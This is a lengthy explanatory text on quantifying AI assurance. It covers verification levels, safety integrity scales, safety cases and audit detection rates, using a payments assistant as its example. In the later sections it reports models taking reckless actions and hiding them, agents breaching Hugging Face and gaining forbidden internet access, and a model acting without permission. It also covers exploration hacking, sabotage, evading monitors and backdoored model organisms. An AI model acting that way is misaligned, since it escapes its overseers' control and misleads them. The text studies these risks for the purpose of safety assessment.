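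A standard test suite is at level 2. Automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that make the system misbehave, is at level 4. A sound probability bound is at level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. The step from 9 to 10 matters less for formal proofs, because people can rely on the proof checker.

The levels rank methods, so a high level doesn't imply a low failure rate. BEAVER computes sound bounds for a single prompt, which puts it at level 9. But in one test it left an average of 18% of the total probability unresolved, so its upper bounds on harm averaged at least 18%. A Clopper–Pearson limit from random testing is hard to place on the scale because it bounds the average failure rate at a stated confidence level even though nearly every input is untested.

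A strong verifier can also rest on a poor specification or world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank separately. World models run from level 0, where assumptions are only implicit in the training data, to level 5, where none is needed because the specification must hold in every possible world. Specifications run from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, a complete account of everything people might want. Two proofs about the payments assistant might score as follows:

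| What the developer proves | Verifier | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment program never pays more than £200 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| The user never ends up worse off, according to a trained simulator and an AI judge | 9 | 1 | 2 |

A company could advertise either assistant as formally verified. The £200 limit is reliable but leaves out most of what the user cares about. The other specification covers far more, but its proof can't be relied on if the simulator doesn't model forged invoices. One system can also mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using rigorous models for engineered parts such as sensors and weaker ones for people.

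### Integrity levels and assurance levels

Older industries have scales of their own. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often a system may fail dangerously:

| Level | Chance of failure each time the system is needed | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
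| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, explains in its guidance on the standard that the chance per use applies to systems needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly rate applies to systems used more often or continuously.

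Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) by comparing the risk without the safety system to the risk they will tolerate. Suppose a user receives one forged final demand a year, and the bank will tolerate one payment on such a demand in 500 years of use. A separate fraud check may then miss at most one in 500, which requires SIL 2. The assistant itself works continuously, so its hourly failure rate is the better comparison. A guarantee of at most a 1% chance of an unauthorised payment over 1,000 payments, at five a day, allows about two failures per million hours, which meets only SIL 1, the lowest level.

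HSE also counts a person who must respond to an alarm as part of the safety system. It typically assumes that this person fails one time in ten, or one time in 100 at best. If these rates also applied to users approving each household payment, user approval would be a weak safeguard by itself.

Requiring a safety integrity level (SIL) is easier than showing that a system meets it. Engineers can calculate how often relays and valves fail, but for software the standard instead lists development methods for each level. A company that follows the methods for SIL 3 can then call its software SIL 3 even though nobody has measured its failure rate.

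The Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security, instead grade how thoroughly evaluators have examined a product. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). iTeh (2026), a standards distributor, describes a 2026 edition that keeps these levels. A separate document, the security target, lists the claims the evaluators checked. A product with modest claims can therefore receive a higher level than one with much stronger claims. Commercial operating systems typically reach EAL4, while EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function. There is little published evidence that products with higher levels are more secure.

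A useful guarantee needs both a failure rate and the strength of the evidence for it. A safety integrity level (SIL) gives only the failure rate, and an evaluation assurance level (EAL) gives only the depth of the examination. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes a method for arguing that systems are dependable, combines the two in an example claim of 95% confidence that a system's reliability is better than 99.9%.

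### Mistakes in the argument itself

Even a sound method produces a wrong bound if someone applies it wrongly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report on a possible catastrophe gives its probability only on the condition that the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

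Pr(*X*) = Pr(*X* | *A*) Pr(*A*) + Pr(*X* | not *A*) Pr(not *A*).

Suppose a developer calculates that the assistant has at most a one-in-a-million chance of emptying a user's account. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that this bound is based on a mistake, in which case the chance of harm is 10%. The overall risk is then up to 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in 1,000. Tightening the bound to one in a billion would barely change this total, but halving the chance of a mistake would nearly halve it. A formal proof would reduce the first term to zero but leave the second unchanged.

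Assuming a 1% chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite a sample of *Nature* and *British Medical Journal* papers in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and transcription.

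"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes mistakes in the background theory, in the model of the particular problem, and in the calculation. For example, the developer of a customer service assistant might wrongly treat failures as independent (theory), leave refunds out of the test (model), or run a script that counts crashed tests as passes (calculation).

One of their cases is a 1999 analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. It put the risk that the collider would create matter capable of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give it about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody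 would have been around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but the safety report had relied on a flawed argument throughout those five years.

For a moderate estimate, a mistake in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but a one-in-a-million estimate leaves far more room for error above it than below. Ord and colleagues agree that every argument might contain a mistake, so some doubt always remains, but an independent second argument can reduce it. If two arguments each support the one-in-a-million bound and each has a separate 1% chance of being flawed, both fail only one time in 10,000, and the overall risk falls to about one in 90,000. If both rely on the same reviewers to label payments, however, one kind of error that the reviewers miss could undermine both arguments.

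Doubt can also build up within a single argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a method that applies the union bound to the doubts about an argument's parts. With ten parts and a 1% doubt about each, the doubt about the conclusion could be as high as 10%. This assumes that the conclusion follows from the parts.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have good reason to trust a program but be unable to give a full set of prior probabilities. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then derives the most cautious conclusion consistent with them.

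Suppose an engineer has reviewed the short program that enforces the £200 limit and is 90% sure it has no fault. The engineer has no opinion about how often a faulty version would fail. The program then handles 10,000 requests without a failure. The table shows what the engineer should conclude for different failure rates of a faulty version.

| Failure rate if faulty | Chance of 10,000 clean requests | Credence in a fault afterwards | Chance that the next request fails |
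|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.0005% | 5 in a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 3.9% | 3.9 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9.1% | 0.9 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 9.9% | 0.1 in a million |

A program that failed often would almost certainly have failed during the test, and one that fails very rarely is unlikely to fail on the next request. The worst case is a failure rate of about one in 10,000. The engineer can therefore conclude that the next request has at most about a four in a million chance of failing, without guessing the failure rate of a faulty program.

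*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst case for any number of future requests. In this example, the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 requests is at most 2.6%. Without the prior belief, the 95% confidence limit from the same clean test would allow a chance as high as 95%. The 2.6% comes from a failure rate of about one in 14,000, which differs slightly from the worst case for a single request. Salako and Muhammad describe the method's caution as relative because the most cautious prior depends on the question.

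The result depends heavily on the starting belief. If the engineer were only 50% sure that the program had no fault, the limit for the next 10,000 requests would rise from 2.6% to 17%. Few people could defend even 50% for a large neural network. A weaker belief may not help much. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. If this is all the assessor believes, no clean record can bring the cautious estimate below 0.001, because the true value could be just below that.

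The calculation also assumes that the test results are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the results may be correlated, a long record without failures can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. This is because a program that fails occasionally and independently is unlikely to produce a very long record without failures, but an unreliable program may easily produce one if its test results tend to be the same. An assistant that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would also produce such a record.

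### Rewriting a vague assurance

"Our assistant always puts you first" gives a user nothing to check. With invented numbers, the developer could replace it with this:

> Version 4.2 handled 300,000 payment requests, drawn at random from those our users made between March and May, and made no payment that the user had not authorised for the task. With 95% confidence, it makes unauthorised payments on at most one in 100,000 such requests. Someone who makes five payment requests a day therefore has at most a 1.8% chance of any unauthorised payment in a year. These figures are averages over ordinary requests. They do not cover emails written to deceive the assistant, authorised payments for worthless goods, or later versions. We think there is about a 5% chance that a mistake in our test or calculation has made them too low. Separately, the bank's software refuses any payment above £200. We have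 proved this about the software's code, but not about the computer it runs on.

Suppose a user accepts the 1.8% figure and assumes a 50% chance of an unauthorised payment in a year if the developer has made a mistake. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 1.8% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 4%. The new wording is less useful for advertising than the slogan, but a bank can use it to decide what to ask for next, starting with a test on deceptive emails.

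### Reporting AI risk in numbers

Some researchers want developers to report larger risks from AI in numbers as well. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk. It proposes a six-step method that divides a scenario into measurable stages, from a model's ability to the eventual harm, and gives each stage a numerical estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. Its estimates come from a panel of human experts and, as an experiment, from language models simulating experts.

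Developers' own documents can fall well short of quantifying the risk they tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10% on whether it expressed its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers, as partial credit for mentioning an intention to quantify risks. The same developer scored 0% on whether it defined its tolerance fully by severity and probability.

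The usual objection to numerical scores is false precision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that scores can hide uncertainty and mislead people, particularly when they are used to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources. It adds that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as clear estimates.

Supporters reply that experts can find exactly where they disagree if they publish numbers, but not if they use words such as "unlikely". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when people must choose and doing nothing is one of the options.

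This is a good reply when people know which harms to estimate. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for the most advanced AI they often don't, because nobody has yet imagined some of the possible harms. It notes that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count harm from drugs. Unauthorised payments can already be counted, so the objection is weaker for the payments assistant. For a general-purpose system, a total covers only the harms someone has listed, so it may understate the risk.

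Developers can more easily avoid false precision if they publish a range and explain where it comes from. Suppose experts estimate a 0.1% to 10% chance that the argument for the one-in-a-million bound contains a mistake, and agree that the chance of harm would be 10% if it does. The overall risk is then between about one in 10,000 and one in 100. That range is wide, but it is much more informative to a bank than the original bound, and it shows that the experts disagree mainly about how far to trust the argument.

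## Safety cases and the evidence developers now give

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A bank deciding whether to give the payments assistant access to its customers' accounts would want to see how the developer's tests and proofs support that conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the UK's nuclear industry in 1965 and cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in one widely used notation.

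*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents.

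### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Buhl and colleagues use a notation made up mainly of claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters. A safety case's author starts with a claim about the whole system and splits it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. The author then argues why the smaller claims or the evidence are enough to support each claim. The author also has to explain what has been done about defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

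Suppose a bank's 10,000 customers each make five payments a day through the assistant, or 4.5 million over 90 days. The developer claims that the assistant will cost these customers at most £9,000 in total, on average, over that period. With the invented test results used earlier, the outline might be:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes an unauthorised payment on at most one request in 100,000 | 300,000 test requests without one | The assistant recognises tests and behaves better in them |
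| Customers' requests will resemble the test requests | The developer drew the tests at random from real requests | Fraudsters start writing emails aimed at the assistant |
| No payment exceeds £200 | A proof about the bank's software | The bank's computer has a hardware fault |

The argument joins these claims by multiplication. At a rate of one in 100,000, 4.5 million payments would include at most 45 unauthorised payments on average, and 45 × £200 is £9,000. The argument also needs a side-claim that unauthorised payments are the only way the assistant can cost customers money. This is false, because the assistant could also fail to pay a bill on time, leaving the customer with a late fee. The developer would have to add a claim about late fees or restrict the main claim to unauthorised payments.

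The developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, such as an audit of payments in real use. If no such evidence exists, the developer can narrow the claim or say how much doubt remains.

### A safety case based on debate

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it sends back something like a research paper, and staff reset the data centre. The developer trains the agent through debate, which rewards AI systems for exposing each other's errors, and continues this training while the agent is in use. The argument depends on four claims:

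1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, *ε*, during use.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The main threat to the claim about training is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would score well, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that debater probably wasn't avoiding better strategies.

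The claim about correct answers is hard to support because people can't check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary computation that would work through every possible argument and counterargument, with a simulated human judge deciding each one. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this computation, and that the computation's answers are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published a theorem for the comparison that applies to stable arguments. Whether the answers are true depends largely on the judges. Their random errors should average out over training, but a shared bias would not. A debater might also change the meaning of a word between parts of an argument, and judges who see only single steps could miss this.

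The claim that some errors are tolerable holds only when the stakes are low. If one decision can do at most *ρ* of damage and the developer retrains the system every *k* decisions, up to *ρk* of damage can occur before any correction. For a payments assistant limited to £200 per payment and retrained after every 50 payments, that is £10,000, which a bank could absorb but many households could not. If a single action could be catastrophic, this claim fails, and the developer cannot rely on continued training either, because the correction would come too late.

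Buhl and colleagues propose estimating how many bad actions sabotage requires and showing that the agent is very unlikely to take that many before the next reset. Suppose sabotage requires ten bad actions in a run of 1,000, and the agent takes one bad action per 1,000 on average. If bad actions are independent, ten or more will occur in about one run in nine million. But an agent that took ten bad actions in one run out of ten and none in the rest would have the same average, and its sabotage would succeed in 10% of runs. The developer therefore also needs evidence that bad actions don't cluster, or a limit on their number that holds within every run.

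Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Their outline leaves some of the evidence blank, including any support for the claim that small errors won't change the outcome of a debate. These gaps show researchers which results would strengthen the argument most.

### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of the engineering process behind it. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through decisions they take throughout its development, and testing is only one step in that process. In safety cases for AI, researchers tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong.

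They propose that developers identify hazards before training begins, record them in a log, reduce each one where possible, and name a person who accepts the remaining risk. The developer would then update the safety case as the system changed, until the system was retired. For the payments assistant, this might mean deciding before training not to reward the model for clearing bills quickly, and recording why. Their example covers two hazards, a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to be aligned. It lists controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards.

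Feakins and colleagues also find weak arguments in published work. One outline links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough. Some researchers consider only catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. This leaves it unclear whether a misaligned goal counts as a hazard before it causes harm on that scale.

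These criticisms apply less to the debate-based sketch, which relies mainly on how the developer trains the agent. Some engineering methods also transfer badly to AI. Engineers usually combine the probability of harm with its severity, but Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity seems infinite if the harm is the end of humanity, so even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk. UK safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a company to stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By itself, this rule sets no upper limit on the remaining risk.

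Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely when they may be misaligned, objects to the whole approach. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that must produce an argument for safety may indeed stop looking for problems once it has that argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, and that engineers have long criticised "paper safety", in which the document only justifies a decision already made. Their reply describes how companies should write safety cases, but it doesn't show that companies racing to release models would write them that way.

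Another proposal is for someone to write an opposing "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues note that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

### Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts a developer has given of its own model's alignment. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used widely for its own work and released to a limited set of customers. The report assesses whether the model might act on its own in ways that make later disasters much more likely, for example by undermining safety research or planting weaknesses in code. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models", and has "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the six routes to harm examined in the report.

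For the model to cause harm, it must attempt something harmful and succeed. Anthropic found no sign of hidden harmful goals, which could mean that the model has none, that it concealed them, or that the tests never triggered them. Anthropic considers concealment unlikely because the model is bad at hiding what it is doing. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8% of cases when it wrote out long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic also examined how the model behaved while its staff used it for real work, to reduce the chance that the tests had missed something.

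The report lists 21 reasons to expect that the six routes won't lead to harm, and rates none above moderate (11 are moderate and ten are weak). Several moderate reasons can together justify a confident conclusion, but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption.

Anthropic says the model is its best-aligned so far by almost every measure, but riskier than its predecessors because it is more capable and works with less supervision. For example, a new payments assistant that failed half as often per payment as the old one but made ten times as many unsupervised payments would cause five times as many unsupervised failures.

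Anthropic also reports that the model sometimes took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and that in rare cases earlier versions appeared to hide having done so. Anthropic did not know how risky this behaviour was when it first used the model internally. A technical error also gave scoring software access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, which could have taught the model to control what it writes in that reasoning. Anthropic says its standard of rigour would be inadequate for more capable models.

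In the report, "very low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million, and "moderate confidence" does not specify a numerical confidence level. The report does give some rates. For example, Anthropic found that the model was dishonest about its reckless actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two in a million responses. That figure comes from automated monitoring, so it leaves out anything the monitors missed.

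### OpenAI's reviews and outside assessors

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says the incident showed why it should not rely only on isolating highly capable models from other computers. In a safety case, many other claims would have depended on the false claim that the agents could not get out.

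OpenAI then cancelled a release in September because of the results of alignment tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's explanation that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. That month OpenAI also published a proposal for making a safety case before training a new model. The blogger thought the proposal would greatly improve on current practice if fully implemented, but was unsure whether it would be enough. It partly answers the York engineers' complaint, because a model can cause harm before anyone decides to release it.

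The November account describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain that the model is aligned. As the model gains access to more systems and its mistakes could do more damage, OpenAI relies more on controls in the surrounding software and on the model's alignment, which makes the evidence for alignment more important.

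OpenAI has also made some claims that an outsider could check. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's account, describes a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction. OpenAI had earlier stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained internet access it was not supposed to have.

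Four outside organisations will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro also reports that California is suing OpenAI and alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control", including the one at Hugging Face. These are allegations, but they show why a regulator might not accept a company's own account of its safety.

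### Detection rates

Finding no warning signs is useful evidence only if the tests would probably have found any that existed. Suppose 5% of models like the one under test are misaligned, and the test never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are misaligned and 950 are not. A test that catches 80% of the misaligned models misses 10, so 960 models pass, and about 1% of those are misaligned. A test that catches only 20% misses 40, so 990 pass, and about 4% of those are misaligned.

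In general, if the credence in misalignment before the test is *m* and the detection rate is *d*, the credence after a clean result is

*m*(1 − *d*)/(*m*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *m*).

| Share of misaligned models the test catches | Credence in misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

A single test can detect some kinds of misbehaviour much more reliably than others. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors at its current settings, the monitor flagged every transcript in a set of artificial examples of dangerous behaviour, and five of seven real transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or security risks. It flagged almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy devised by a METR employee. Anthropic argues that the monitored model is unlikely to find such strategies without being told about the monitor's weaknesses.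 The absence of flags from this monitor is therefore good evidence against clumsy misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against misbehaviour by a model that knows how the monitor works.

A monitor is more likely to catch a model that misbehaves repeatedly. If it has an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of two. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts if it made any. Even if a model tried to misbehave exactly once over many opportunities, and chose the best possible rate for doing so, there would be about a 63% chance that it misbehaved either never or more than once. But that includes the 37% chance that it never misbehaves. If it misbehaves at all, it does so exactly once about 58% of the time. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends more on its other point, that the model would be bad at choosing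 the right rate.

### Testing the tests with planted faults

Developers can measure a detection rate by deliberately training or instructing a model to misbehave and then checking whether an audit notices. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the animals biologists study in laboratories. Anthropic gives these results for Claude models:

| Planted fault | Who looked for it | Result |
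|---|---|---|
| One small model with a subtle flaw, trained to be hard to discover | Human investigators | Found |
| Ten odd behaviours, produced by instructions | An automated auditor | 7 of 10 found |
| Four models trained to be subtly misaligned | An automated auditor, then a brief human review | 4 of 4 found |
| Three models trained to undermine Anthropic | A person working with an automated auditor | 3 of 3 found |
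| One model that adds bugs to code only in certain conditions | Anthropic's alignment audit | Missed |

Audits have been tested on only a few planted faults, so their detection rates are uncertain. If an audit catches three planted faults out of three, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the audit's detection rate is above about 37%. At that rate, a clean audit would lower the estimated probability of misalignment from 5% to 3.2%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 80% would require catching 14 faults in a row.

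Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Of the models in these exercises, Anthropic extensively optimised only the first in the table to make its flaw hard to discover. The three models that tried to undermine the company were not explicitly trained in concealment. False alarms are another concern. The review that found serious deception in all four subtly misaligned models also found milder problems in all four ordinary models used for comparison, which Anthropic attributes to how it had trained them. In the exercise with the three hostile models, however, the auditors did not flag either of the two harmless models.

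The missed model misbehaved only in conditions that neither the audit nor Anthropic's ordinary use produced. Anthropic points out that a real model with this flaw would do no harm until staff began using it differently, for example with a new tool. Anthropic's separate monitoring system did detect the harmful behaviour when it occurred, which is encouraging because the audit had missed the model.

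### Checks that fail together

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of misaligned models. If their misses are independent, only 1% of misaligned models pass both checks. If they miss the same models, 10% pass both, and the second check adds nothing. If the initial probability of misalignment is 5%, two clean results would lower it to about 0.05% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

Partial overlap is enough to remove most of the benefit. If half of each check's misses come from one shared blind spot and the rest are independent, about 5.3% of misaligned models get past both checks, more than five times the rate for independent checks.

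Much of Anthropic's case depends on the model being bad at keeping secrets. This is a reason to trust the audits, because a misaligned model would probably have revealed its misalignment, and to trust the monitoring, because a model planning something harmful would probably reveal the plan in its reasoning. If the model can keep secrets better than it appeared to, both the audits and the monitoring are less reliable. Anthropic acknowledges that the model could have deliberately done badly on the secrecy tests, but considers this unlikely.

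The monitors are also Claude models, so they may share blind spots with the model they watch, or cooperate with it. Anthropic had researchers spend tens of hours reading transcripts, including some chosen at random or by other methods that didn't rely on the monitors' scores. They found that the monitors had missed few important problems, and they saw no sign that the monitors were deliberately cooperating with the model. Outside assessors could add another independent check if they run their own tests and don't rely only on the developer's monitors to decide what to examine.

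Repeating a check has the same weakness. In the debate-based sketch, the developer would use the agent's research paper only if it survived several debates. If each debate independently missed a false claim half the time, ten debates would all miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if a bias in the simulated judge makes the first nine debates miss it, the tenth will probably miss it too. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of argument, such as a theorem about training, tests of behaviour and studies of the model's internal workings.

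Shared errors could become more common as AI systems take over alignment research. Suppose copies of one model write ten papers, each concluding that the next model is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models form goals, they provide little more evidence than one paper would. This could happen without sabotage, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Training also rewards models for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people overlook. Human reviewers also share biases, and would have less time for each paper if the number of papers grew.

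In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, but a company might not discover that it wrongly judged a model safe until after it has released the model and the model has done serious harm. Developers can test earlier whether two reviewers, human or AI, tend to miss the same flaws. They can plant 100 flaws in a piece of work and have each reviewer check it separately. If each misses ten and their errors are independent, they should miss about one in common. If they miss eight or nine of the same flaws, the developer should count their two approvals as little more than one approval.
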